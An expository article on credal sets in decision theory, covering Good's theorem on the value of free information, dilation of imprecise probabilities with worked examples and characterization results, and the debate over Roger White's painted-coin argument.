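# Dilation and the refusal of free information by agents with credal sets

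## What is a credal set, and why is free information supposed to be worth having?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain about the world. In its standard form, she has one probability function over the ways the world might be and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Such an agent never has reason to pay to avoid free information, which is evidence that costs nothing and leaves the available acts and the utilities of their outcomes unchanged. This result is called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good.

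Some philosophers and statisticians think that a single probability function is often more precise than the evidence justifies. They instead represent an agent's beliefs by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. An experiment may make such an agent's beliefs about some event less precise whatever the experiment's result, which is called dilation. Under some decision rules, she would then pay to avoid learning the result. There has been disagreement since the 1970s about whether this discredits credal sets, only those decision rules, or neither.

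### Credences, expected utility and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of degree, require an agent's credences to obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, her credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to 1, and her credence that one of two such possibilities holds is the sum of her credences in each. To make choices, she also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome would be. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the possibilities, weighted by her credences.

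Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. An agent knows that the weather is sunny, windy or rainy, and gives each a credence of one third. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, so its expected utility is (14 + 6 + 1)/3 = 7, and she stays in.

Now suppose she learns that it is not raining. The standard rule for revising credences is conditioning: after learning E, her credence in any claim H becomes her old conditional probability

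P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Rain drops out, sun and wind rise to one half each, and going out is now worth 10. She goes out.

An evidence partition is a list of mutually exclusive results, one of which the agent will learn. For an agent deciding whether to look out of the window, the partition might be "raining" and "not raining", and she has to weigh both results. A precise agent has a single probability function and maximizes expected utility.

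### Sets of probability functions

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent an agent's beliefs, so the agent doesn't have to assign an exact probability to every claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difficulty of being exact with a question like how confident anyone should be that the world will warm by more than four degrees before 2080. If the answer is 0.75, it asks, why not 0.7497? Each function in a credal set is like a committee member with a complete and exact set of opinions, and the committee as a whole represents the agent's beliefs.

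The lower probability of an event is the lowest value that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since a set need not contain its own extremes.) Each can be calculated from the other, since the upper probability of rain is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain. An act also has an expected utility for each member instead of just one, so "choose the act with the highest expected utility" no longer always determines a choice. Several rival decision rules could replace it.

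A credal set contains more information than an event's interval. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the other sixty blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A natural credal set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3, and blue and yellow each anything from 0 to 2/3. In every member of the set, the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to 2/3, but the two intervals alone don't show this. Such links between probabilities within each member matter a good deal for dilation.

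The usual way to update a credal set is member-by-member conditioning, which drops any member that gave the evidence probability 0 and conditions the rest on the evidence. The results form the new credal set. Suppose someone draws a marble from Ellsberg's urn and reports only that it is not yellow. A member that gave blue probability 0 now gives red probability 1. A member that gave blue probability 2/3 already gave yellow probability 0, so its probability for red stays at 1/3. The probability of red, which was exactly 1/3, therefore now ranges from 1/3 to 1. If the report had been "yellow", every remaining member would give red probability 0.

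The main argument for credal sets is that evidence can be too limited to single out one number. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another coin of unknown bias has never been tossed. A precise agent will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases. James Joyce, whose argument is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that these are different states of belief and that the difference is worth representing. With credal sets, the first coin gets exactly 0.5 and the second gets the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise credences reply that they can represent the difference too, because another toss will hardly change the credence about the first coin but will change the credence about the second a lot. This seems right, but it does not justify preferring to bet on the first coin, as many people do. In Ellsberg's urn, people commonly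 prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and also a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. One can hold that people who choose this way are making a mistake, perhaps because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged it.

Isaac Levi, who introduced the term "credal set", insisted on distinguishing two reasons for using one. An agent may have a precise belief that nobody, herself included, can measure exactly, which Levi called imprecision. Or there may be no exact number to measure, which he called indeterminacy. Levi was interested in indeterminacy, where an agent can see her own mind perfectly well and still judge that a definite figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", as he put it in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia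 of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes. Good is usually taken to represent the first view. He accepted intervals for most subjective probabilities, and many readers take him to have thought that a precise function sits behind them in a "black box" to which the agent has only indirect access.

The distinction has consequences for choice. If the vagueness is only in the measuring, the agent is a precise agent who cannot read her own dial, and Good's theorem covers her like any other. The trouble with free information is a trouble for indeterminate belief. (Levi also required credal sets to be convex, so that any weighted average of two members is a member as well. Not everyone who works with credal sets agrees.)

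### Good's theorem

Suppose a precise agent must choose from a fixed list of acts but can first learn, for free, which result in an evidence partition is true. If she will update by conditioning, learning before she chooses has at least as much expected utility as choosing now. It has strictly more if she gives some credence to a result after which the act she would have chosen now is no longer among the best.

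Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate this with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The agent may accept or decline a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before deciding, she can find out which urn was chosen.

| | Urn X (probability 1/2) | Urn Y (probability 1/2) | Average |
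|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

If she does not learn which urn it is, she has to pick one row for both columns, and the better row is the bet, worth 1 on average. If she does learn, she can pick the best entry in each column, betting if it is urn X and abstaining if it is urn Y. That is worth 1.5 on average, so learning is worth half a unit to her.

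The general proof is the same table with letters in it. Let v(a, e) be what act a contributes under result e, that is, the sum over all states h of P(h and e) times the utility of a in h. Exactly one result is true, so the expected utility of a is the sum of v(a, e) over all the results. An agent who chooses without learning must settle on a single act, and the best she can do is

max over a of [ Σ over e of v(a, e) ].

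An agent who learns e picks the act with the highest expected utility given e. That is the act with the highest v(a, e), since the two quantities differ only by the factor P(e), which is the same for every act. Looking ahead, then, she expects

Σ over e of [ max over a of v(a, e) ].

Let a* be the best single act. Under each result, the best act for that result does at least as well as a* does. Add up over the results and the second expression comes out at least as large as the first. An average of maxima is never below the maximum average, and that is all there is to it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the agent to a government that wants to maximize total income: if it can give each US state whichever tax regime suits that state best, it cannot end up with less than it would get from the best uniform regime. (This assumes nobody moves.)

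Learning which urn the marble comes from need not reveal its colour. Bradley and Steele also consider urns with eight black and two white marbles in X and the reverse in Y. The bet is then worth 2.2 if the urn is X and −0.2 if it is Y, so the agent declines it if she learns the urn is Y, and learning is worth 1.1 against 1 for not learning. If the split is seven and three instead, the bet is worth 1.8 on X and 0.2 on Y, so she takes it either way. Learning is then worth exactly 1, so she gains nothing from it but still has no reason to pay to avoid it.

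### Where the theorem came from

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the question behind the theorem to the Cambridge philosophers C. D. Broad and John Maynard Keynes, who raised it before anyone had proved the theorem. They wondered why anyone should prefer to act on a probability based on more evidence when the probability based on less is just as correctly calculated. Keynes found the matter "highly perplexing".

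Frank Ramsey, a younger Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who died in January 1930, had an answer but never published it. His two-page note appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). It considers how much a decision is worth to someone who has credence p in some proposition and chooses the best option given p, and it shows that the graph of this value against p bends upwards. In the urn bet, credence p in black gives the bet an expected utility of 4p − 1, so the decision is worth 4p − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. At p = 1/2 it is worth 1. Learning the urn will send p to 1 or to 0 with equal probability, and the decision is then worth 3 or 0, for an average of 1.5. This average is the midpoint of the straight line between the two ends of the graph. A graph that bends upwards never rises above such a line, and the height of the gap between them is the value of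 the knowledge.

Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, published a version of the argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the result independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Good published his three-page paper in 1967 in response to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had raised the old Cambridge puzzle again ten years earlier with the example of a bet on a racehorse. The argument is now known by Good's name.

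### Bad news and bad luck

A particular result can lower the agent's expected utility. If she learns that the coin picked urn Y, it falls from 1 to 0. But the fall reflects bad news about the urn, and learning did not cause it. By her new credences, the bet she would otherwise have taken is worth −1, so she is glad she found out before choosing. Pettigrew uses this idea to give a second argument for the theorem. Whatever the result, the agent will afterwards rate the act she then picks at least as highly as the one she would have picked without the evidence. If she would be glad of the evidence on every possible result, she should want it now. This last step relies on Savage's Sure Thing Principle: if you would prefer one option to another whether you learned that a claim is true or that it is false, you should prefer it before you know which.

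True evidence can also leave an agent worse off. If it is in fact windy, the agent who was choosing whether to go outside would have stayed in and got 8 had she learned nothing. Learning, correctly, that it is not raining sends her out into the wind, where she gets 6. Checking for rain was still a good idea given what she believed. It leaves her 2 worse off if the weather is windy, 6 better off if it is sunny and no different if it is rainy, and she thought the three equally likely, so she expected to gain on average. The theorem is about this average, as the agent calculates it before she learns any result.

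### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof assumes that the agent has precise credences, chooses by expected utility, and updates by conditioning, and that the evidence is free. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" because he thinks these assumptions are substantial.

Ahmed and Salow count information as free only if getting it involves no loss of money, time or opportunities and nothing else the agent minds, and if making the observation doesn't affect the events on which the success of her acts depends. Bradley and Steele require the utilities of the outcomes to be the same whether or not she learns. In their example of information that fails this condition, a friend offers to tell you how the novel you are reading ends. You would lose no money and hardly any time, but the remaining chapters would be worth less to you,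 so the information isn't free and refusing it is no counterexample to the theorem. The same goes for the details of your own surprise party. A determined defender of the theorem could explain away almost any refusal by finding a hidden drawback to learning. That is harder to do with the credal-set examples, because the prizes and the value the agent puts on them are the same whether or not she learns.

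The possible results also have to form a partition, and Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which they arguably do not. A clock has one hand, no markings and sixty possible positions, and a glance can only narrow the position down to three neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the agent's evidence is that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is even, and she will lose. If the hand is at an even position, she will buy the opposite bet and lose that. Since she can work this out beforehand, she should refuse to look. The possible results overlap, and when she receives one, she cannot tell which one it is. Epistemologists dispute whether evidence can be like that, but none of the credal-set cases depends on it.

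Good's theorem survives some changes to its assumptions about expected utility and conditioning. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to agents who learn nothing for certain but shift their credences over the possible results. But Pettigrew reports that the theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's evidential decision theory, which weighs each act's outcomes by their probability given that the agent performs it.

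The remaining assumption is that credences are precise. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) puts the theorem in the form that matters most for credal sets, namely that a rational agent with precise credences will never pay to turn down free evidence. An agent with a credal set may be allowed or even required to pay, depending on the decision rule, because the act she picks after learning need not be the one with the highest expected utility under any given member of the set. Good himself raised this difficulty in 1974 and credited it to Levi and to the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

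## What is dilation, and when does it happen?

An evidence partition dilates an event if every result in it would widen the event's probability interval. This happens in some experiments, but not when the agent learns whether the ball drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow. The report "not yellow" would make her opinion about red less precise, but "yellow" would rule red out.

### The definition and a standard example

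Let E be the event of interest and H any of the results the agent might learn. Write L(E) and U(E) for the lower and upper probability of E, and L(E | H) and U(E | H) for the same two bounds after member-by-member conditioning on H. The partition dilates E if, for every result H,

L(E | H) < L(E) ≤ U(E) < U(E | H).

Pedersen and Wheeler use this definition in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, and it requires both ends of the interval to move outwards. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) require only that one end move outwards under each result while the other does not move inwards. They call it "strict dilation" when both ends move outwards. The difference matters for an event whose lower probability is 0, since its interval can only grow upwards. *Demystifying Dilation*, also by Pedersen and Wheeler, mentions a weaker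 notion, in which the interval widens under at least one result and stays the same or widens under the others. Every example of dilation below meets the strict definition.

In the standard example, the agent knows very little about an event G, so its probability for G ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A fair coin is also tossed, and the toss is independent of G under every member of the credal set. Let E be the event that either G occurs and the coin lands heads, or G does not occur and the coin lands tails. A member that assigns G probability g divides its probability as follows.

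| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| G occurs | g/2 (E occurs) | g/2 |
| G fails | (1 − g)/2 | (1 − g)/2 (E occurs) |

The probabilities of the two cells in which E occurs add up to 1/2 whatever g is, so the agent starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 for E. She then sees the coin. If it landed heads, E occurs exactly when G does, so each member's probability for E becomes g. If it landed tails, E occurs exactly when G does not, so the probability becomes 1 − g. Either way, the interval for E is now [0.1, 0.9].

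The statistician Peter Walley gives an even starker example. Someone tosses a coin twice, and each toss has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. The probability p of two heads can then be anything from 0, if the second toss always does the opposite of the first, to 1/2, if it always copies the first. The probability of heads on the second toss is 2p after heads on the first and 1 − 2p after tails. Whichever result the agent sees, its probability for heads on the second toss therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1.

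### What widens and what does not

Dilation increases uncertainty in the set as a whole, as writers on the subject often say, but it need not increase uncertainty in the set's members. In the coin case, a member that gives G probability 0.9 moves from 0.5 to 0.9 for E on heads and to 0.1 on tails, so it ends up more certain about E in both cases. A member that gives G probability 0.5 does not move. No member becomes less certain about E, but the set dilates because its members all gave E probability 0.5 at first and give it widely different probabilities after the toss.

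Each member also obeys the ordinary laws of probability, so its starting probability for E is the average of its probabilities after the various results, weighted by the probability it gives each result. An average cannot lie below all the numbers that go into it, so no single member can rise above the old interval under every result. When dilation occurs, the top of the interval therefore cannot come from the same member after every result. Here it comes from the member that gives G probability 0.9 after heads, and from the member that gives G probability 0.1 after tails.

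A precise agent's probability can shift in the same direction under every result only if there are infinitely many results. Pedersen and Wheeler repeat an example in which E has probability 1/2, but has probability 1 given any one of infinitely many results. The function in the example breaks the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add up over infinite lists as they do over finite ones. Dilation, by contrast, can happen with just the two results of a coin toss.

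Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, prove that when an experiment has finitely many possible results, conditioning never produces the reverse of dilation, in which every result brings the interval strictly inside its old bounds. This follows from the averaging argument. A member that gives E its upper probability will give E at least as much probability under at least one result, so the upper end cannot come down every time. With infinitely many results, the reverse of dilation can happen. In their example, the members give an event every probability between 0.4 and 0.6 except the two endpoints, and each result brings all of them to the same number. So an agent can know beforehand that her interval will widen at both ends, but with finitely many results she can never know beforehand that it will narrow at both ends.

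In a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis suggested that "dilation does not introduce any new uncertainty, but it helps revealing it". On his account, the agent already knew little about the combination of E with the result. In the coin case, the probability of "G and heads" runs from 0.05 to 0.45 before anyone looks at the coin, and so does the probability of "not G and tails". These two probabilities always add up to 1/2, so their imprecision cancels out in the probability of E. Seeing the coin rules out one of the two combinations, which leaves nothing to cancel the imprecision in the probability of the other.

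### Disagreement about what the evidence shows

The cause of dilation is that the members disagree about whether the evidence counts for or against the event. If G is probably true, heads is evidence for E. If G is probably false, heads is evidence against it. The usual way to measure this for a single member p is the ratio

S(E, H) = p(E and H) / (p(E) p(H)),

which is the same as p(E | H) / p(E). It is above 1 if H makes E more likely, below 1 if H makes E less likely, and exactly 1 if E and H are independent. In the coin case the ratio for heads is 2g, so it runs from 0.2 to 1.8 across the credal set.

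If the ratio is 1 for every member and every result, conditioning leaves every member's probability for E unchanged, so dilation is impossible. But the interval for E can also stay the same when some ratios are not 1. Suppose one member gives E probability 0.3 whatever the coin shows, another gives it 0.7 whatever the coin shows, and a third gives it 0.4 after heads and 0.6 after tails. The interval is [0.3, 0.7] before and after the result is learned, but E and the coin are not independent for the third member. Pedersen and Wheeler attribute much confusion about dilation to conflating independence for every member with an unchanged interval, which is easy to do because the two coincide for a precise agent.

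In 2014, and in a more general form in 2015, Pedersen and Wheeler proposed an exact criterion based on the ratio. It was that a partition dilates E if and only if two things hold for every result H:

- all members whose p(E | H) is close enough to the lower bound L(E | H) have a ratio below 1;
- all members whose p(E | H) is close enough to the upper bound U(E | H) have a ratio above 1.

In the coin case, "close enough" means within 0.4. The lower bound after heads is 0.1, so every member within 0.4 of it gives G a probability below 0.5 and therefore has a ratio below 1.

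The condition holds whenever dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that it can also hold without dilation. Their example has four possible states and a credal set consisting of two probability functions and all their weighted averages. The first function gives the states probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/24, and the second gives them 5/24, 1/24, 1/24 and 17/24. E is the event that the first or second state is actual, and H is the event that the first or third is.

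| | E at the start | E given H | E given not H |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.625 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Second member | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.06 |

H lowers the probability of E for the first member and raises it for the second, and "not H" does the reverse, so the condition holds. But if the agent learns H, the interval for E widens from [0.25, 0.625] to [0.27, 0.83]. Because its lower end rises, the new interval does not contain the old one.

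The ratio compares a member's new probability with its own old one, while dilation compares it with the lowest or highest old probability in the whole set. Learning H lowers the first member's probability a lot, but it started so high that it doesn't fall below the second member's old probability. In 1994, Wasserman and Seidenfeld found a similar limitation for sets built from two members in this way. Opposite views about the evidence are not enough for dilation, and the uncertainty about how E and H are related must also be large relative to the uncertainty about E itself. They also gave a correct necessary and sufficient condition for partitions with just two results.

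Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, accepted the counterexample and repaired the theorem. In the ratio, they replaced p(E) with L(E) for members near the lower bound and with U(E) for members near the upper bound. The repaired theorem is true, though it comes close to restating the definition of dilation as a ratio. If all the members give E the same prior probability, as in the coin case and Walley's case, then L(E), U(E) and p(E) are equal and the original criterion is also correct.

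They also noticed that in the four-state example, learning whether E is true dilates H, but learning whether H is true doesn't dilate E. The interval for H goes from [0.25, 0.46] to [0.2, 0.83] if E is true and to [0.06, 0.89] if E is false. Dilation can therefore run in only one direction, even though the ratio is the same whichever of the two events comes first.

### Which credal sets dilate

Seidenfeld and Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993 and reviewed its results in a 1994 paper. Several of the results concern the "surface of independence", the set of all probability functions for which E and H are independent. They assume that the credal set is convex and that it is closed, meaning roughly that it includes its endpoints. If a partition dilates E, then for every result H in the partition, the surface intersects the credal set, so at least one member treats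 E and H as independent. In the coin case, this is the member that gives G probability 0.5.

Convexity is necessary here. A credal set with only two members, one giving G probability 0.1 and the other 0.9, dilates E just as the full set does, but neither member lies on the surface. Dilation is also not guaranteed when the surface cuts through the set. The surface cuts through Nielsen and Stewart's four-state set a little under halfway between the two original members, but H does not dilate E.

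A partition is also guaranteed to dilate E if every result in it lowers the probability of E for at least one of the members that start with the lowest probability for E, and raises it for at least one of those that start with the highest. If a member at the bottom of the interval moves down, the lower bound falls, and if a member at the top moves up, the upper bound rises.

Their most far-reaching result is that an agent with any imprecision at all can get dilation by adding a coin or two. Suppose the probability of some event G is imprecise and lies strictly between 0 and 1. If we add a fair coin and a second coin with a suitable known bias, both independent of G and of each other under every member of the credal set, then the toss of the fair coin dilates some event.

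The second coin is needed because the matching trick only works when the interval for G has 1/2 inside it. If the interval is [0.6, 0.8], the event that G matches the fair coin starts at exactly 1/2 and moves to [0.6, 0.8] on heads, which does not contain 1/2. Suppose the second coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Then the event "G occurs and the second coin lands heads" has the interval [0.42, 0.56]. The event that this matches the fair coin has probability exactly 1/2, and moves to [0.42, 0.56] on heads and [0.44, 0.58] on tails. So anyone who accepts that fair coins exist can avoid dilation entirely only by giving up imprecise probabilities. An agent need not meet dilation often, though, since the dilated events are artificial and she may never have to bet on one.

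Dilation also occurs in credal sets that statisticians use in ordinary work, such as contamination classes. A contamination class is built around a best-guess probability function P that may be partly wrong. Each member is a mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to P and weight ε to an arbitrary probability function. Suppose that E and H are independent under P, each with probability 1/2, and that ε is 0.1. The probability of E then runs from 0.45 to 0.55. Conditioning on either H or "not H" widens that range to about 0.41 to 0.59.

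If E and H are correlated under P, dilation needs more contamination. For example, if the two probabilities stay at 1/2 but E and H occur together with probability 0.3 instead of 0.25, a partition into H and "not H" dilates E only if ε is above 0.2. In general, the threshold depends on how far E and H are from independence under P, and is 0 when they are independent. Wasserman and Seidenfeld found similar thresholds for the credal set that contains every function within a given distance of P.

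Some credal sets around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 treat all parts of the interval alike, meaning that shuffling the values of a member's density (how thickly its probability lies at each point) always produces another member. Wasserman and Seidenfeld showed that, among these sets, only the density-ratio classes never dilate anything. A density-ratio class consists of all the probability functions whose density is nowhere more than k times as high as it is anywhere else, for some fixed k.

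It isn't hard to see why these classes escape. If E takes up a share a of the interval, its lower and upper probabilities are

L(E) = a / (a + k(1 − a)) and U(E) = ka / (ka + 1 − a).

Learning H leaves k unchanged and replaces a with the share of H that E takes up. If that share is larger than a, both ends of the interval for E go up, and if it is smaller, both go down. With k = 2 and a = 1/2, the interval is [0.33, 0.67], and it moves to [0.43, 0.75] if E takes up 0.6 of H. However large k is, the lower end never falls while the upper end rises, so the immunity to dilation comes from the shape of the set and not from its size. The immunity is lost if the agent adds a coin that every member of the set agrees is fair, because the new credal set is precise about the coin and imprecise about everything else, and so no longer treats all possibilities alike.

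### How often dilation happens

Whether dilation matters in practice depends partly on what kind of evidence people get. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and a statistician divides the possible biases into ten equal bands and gives each a probability of exactly 1/10, with no opinion about how the probability is spread within a band. If she learned whether the third decimal place of the bias was odd or even, the probability of every band would spread from 1/10 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. In practice she can't learn that, but she can toss the coin, and a toss favours some biases over others only by degrees. A condition that Wasserman and Seidenfeld derive implies that one toss dilates only the two middle bands, which cover biases from 0.4 to 0.6. With a hundred bands, it would still dilate only two, which would cover a fiftieth of the range. They conclude that ordinary statistical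 data seem to reduce the problem, though they leave open how far this holds in general.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld cite cases from statistical work. Weichselberger and Pöhlmann came across dilation in an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Michael Lavine found it when making predictions with an exponential distribution. But Wasserman and Seidenfeld had no measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about. A set prone to dilation will dilate some events, but the event of interest may not be one of them. In 1994 they advised statisticians who work with sets of priors not to worry about dilation, but not to dismiss it as unimportant either.

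Seidenfeld, Wasserman and Timothy Herron proposed measuring the size of a dilation by adding up how far the two ends of the interval move outwards under each result, and taking the smallest total. In the coin case this is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Pedersen and Wheeler object that the figure can be positive without any dilation, because a big move outwards at one end can outweigh a small move inwards at the other. This happens in the four-state example, where the smallest total is about 0.19. Pedersen and Wheeler offer measures meant to be 0 whenever there is no dilation, but they built them on the criterion that Nielsen and Stewart later refuted. No measure of this kind shows how often dilation happens.

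### Spread over all events at once

Dilation concerns one event at a time, but an agent might care more about how far apart the members of her credal set are overall. *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* (Stewart and Nielsen 2022) measures the distance between two probability functions by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The spread of a credal set is the greatest distance between any two of its members (strictly, the least upper bound of these distances). A partition distends the set if the spread grows whichever result the agent learns.

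The coin case involves dilation but not distention. Before the toss, the members differ by up to 0.8 about G. After the toss they still differ by up to 0.8 about G, and now they differ by the same amount about E. The disagreement has reached a new event without becoming any larger. The reverse is possible too. In another of their examples, there are four states again and two members:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
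|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Second member | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The distance between them is 0.1. If the agent learns that the state is 1 or 2, the first member gives state 1 a probability of 1/3 and the second gives it 1/2, so the distance rises to about 0.17. If she learns that it is 3 or 4, the distance rises to about 0.107. The members move apart whatever she learns, but no partition of the four states dilates any event. A third example has both dilation and distention, so neither implies nor rules out the other.

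Stewart and Nielsen criticize a common way of presenting dilation. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, agents who start with different probabilities will almost surely come to agree as they share more and more evidence. Seidenfeld and his co-authors had contrasted dilation with this result, as though dilation were the reverse process. But Blackwell and Dubins measured agreement by the distance between the agents' probabilities over all events, so the short-run opposite of their result is distention, not dilation. Stewart and Nielsen think that some of the attention paid to dilation is undeserved.

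Their own measure is open to a similar challenge, as they acknowledge. Statisticians often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two functions' probabilities. By that measure, the two members in the table move closer together, from about 0.07 apart to about 0.06 after one result and 0.03 after the other, although the same evidence moves them further apart by the original measure.

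## Is dilation a defect in the theory or a correct response to evidence?

Dilation can look like a mistake even when no decision depends on it. An agent who gathers evidence expects to become better informed, but in cases of dilation she knows in advance that her opinion will become vaguer. In 2010, the philosopher Roger White used an example involving a painted coin to argue that agents with credal sets are therefore irrational. Defenders of credal sets reply that a vaguer opinion is correct in such cases.

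### White's coin

Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* presents the case with two characters, Jack and Mark. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Mark has no evidence about some claim G, but he knows that Jack knows whether it is true. Jack paints over the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails. He then writes "G" on one side and "not G" on the other, and tells Mark that the true one is on the heads side. Jack tosses the coin, and Mark sees it land with "G" facing up. How confident should Mark now be that it landed heads?

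The "G" side faces up if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and the coin lands tails. This is the event that dilated in the coin case, and its probability is 1/2 whatever probability g a member of Mark's credal set gives G. So

P(heads | "G" faces up) = (g/2) / (1/2) = g,

and by the same reasoning P(heads | "not G" faces up) = 1 − g. Since Mark has no evidence about G, his credal set contains every value of g from 0 to 1. His credence in heads therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1], whichever side he sees. This is the coin case the other way round. There the agent saw how the coin landed, and her opinion about whether it matched G widened. Mark sees whether it matched G, and his opinion about how it landed widens.

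White thinks this can't be right. Topey sets out the problem as five claims that cannot all be true:

1. Before the toss, Mark's credence in G is the interval [0, 1].
2. Before the toss, his credence in heads is 1/2.
3. After he sees the "G" side, his credences in G and in heads are the same.
4. The toss does not change his credence in G.
5. The toss does not change his credence in heads.

If Mark's credences in heads and in G start out different and end up the same, at least one of them must have changed. It's hard to deny that they end up the same, because Mark is now certain that the coin landed heads if and only if G is true. It's also hard to deny that his credence in heads starts at 1/2. Under David Lewis's Principal Principle, agents should match their credence in an outcome to its known chance unless they have more direct evidence about it, and Mark has none yet. How a fair coin lands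 also gives him no information about G. White concludes that Mark's credence in G should have been precise all along. Joyce keeps the imprecise credence and accepts that Mark's credence in heads changes.

### Does Mark learn anything about the toss?

White complains that the side facing up has no bearing on whether a fair coin landed heads, given that Mark knows nothing about G. Joyce replies that what Mark sees is "highly evidentially relevant" to the toss, but Mark doesn't know in which direction. If Jack now tells him that G is true, Mark can conclude that the coin landed heads. If Jack had told him this before the toss, Mark would have learned nothing about how the coin would land. After seeing the "G" side, Mark knows that the coin landed heads if and only if G is true, so his opinion about the toss can't be any more definite than his opinion about G.

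The arithmetic supports Joyce. A member's probability for heads moves from 1/2 to g, so it stays the same only if g is 1/2. If Mark's credence in heads shouldn't move, then every member must give G a probability of exactly 1/2. That requirement is an application of the principle of indifference, which tells agents to divide their credence equally between possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. People who use credal sets reject this principle, so White can't assume its result in an argument against them.

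Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, think that Joyce has answered this complaint adequately, and that Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum have too, in *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015). Hart and Titelbaum trace the surprise to Mark's learning an "if and only if" statement. Such statements have surprising effects on precise credences too. If Mark had a precise credence of 0.9 in G, seeing the "G" side would raise his credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.9, although he knows that the coin is fair and Jack has told him nothing else about the toss. This may feel as odd as dilation, but it follows from ordinary conditioning and involves no credal set, so the feeling that the painted side can't be relevant is a poor guide. However, the precise case doesn't reproduce dilation. Seeing "not G" would have lowered Mark's credence in heads to 0.1, so he could not have predicted the direction of the change.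 With a credal set he can predict that the interval will widen, and this needs a separate defence.

Goutis's suggestion that dilation reveals uncertainty the agent already had offers a partial defence of dilation. Mark's credence in heads was precise only because his uncertainty about G cancelled out. Eva and Stern also list Bradley and Steele among the writers who argue that dilation is less of a problem than it first seems, and may even be a natural part of good reasoning.

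### Proper and improper dilation

The defence so far assumes that the credal set correctly represents what the agent knows. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation "proper" if it does, and "improper" if the set leaves out something she knows about how the events are related. Walley's two tosses are a case of proper dilation, because the agent has no idea whether the second toss depends on the first.

Improper dilation is easy to produce by accident. A contamination class built around a probability function that treats two events as independent also contains functions that treat them as dependent, and learning about one event can then dilate the agent's probability for the other. If she knows that the events are independent, she should have left those functions out. The widening then shows that she chose the wrong set and gives her no reason to doubt her original opinion.

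White's coin is a less clear case. Pedersen and Wheeler discuss a version in which a second coin of unknown bias replaces G, and someone announces whether the two coins match. They think Joyce is right that the announcement and the fair coin are dependent, and that White is right that the announcement should leave the agent's estimate for the fair coin at 1/2. They regard these views as compatible because, with credal sets, one event can be irrelevant to the estimate of another without the two being independent. Irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. They offer their model as proof that the two intuitions can be combined, but don't insist that it is the correct one.

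It isn't clear that a single credal set can combine them. Take any member that gives heads probability 1/2 after "match" and also after "no match", and suppose it gives "match" probability m. The second coin lands heads if the first lands heads and they match, or if the first lands tails and they don't. So this member gives heads on the second coin probability

m/2 + (1 − m)/2 = 1/2.

If the announcement leaves the estimate for the fair coin at exactly 1/2, it must do so for every member of the credal set, and then the second coin's bias is no longer unknown. Pedersen and Wheeler avoid this result by constructing one set of probabilities for the question about the fair coin and another for the question about the match. An agent who conditions member by member has only one set. That set already includes everything she knows about the relation between the coins, namely that the tosses are independent,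 and it still dilates. This looks like proper dilation by Pedersen and Wheeler's definition.

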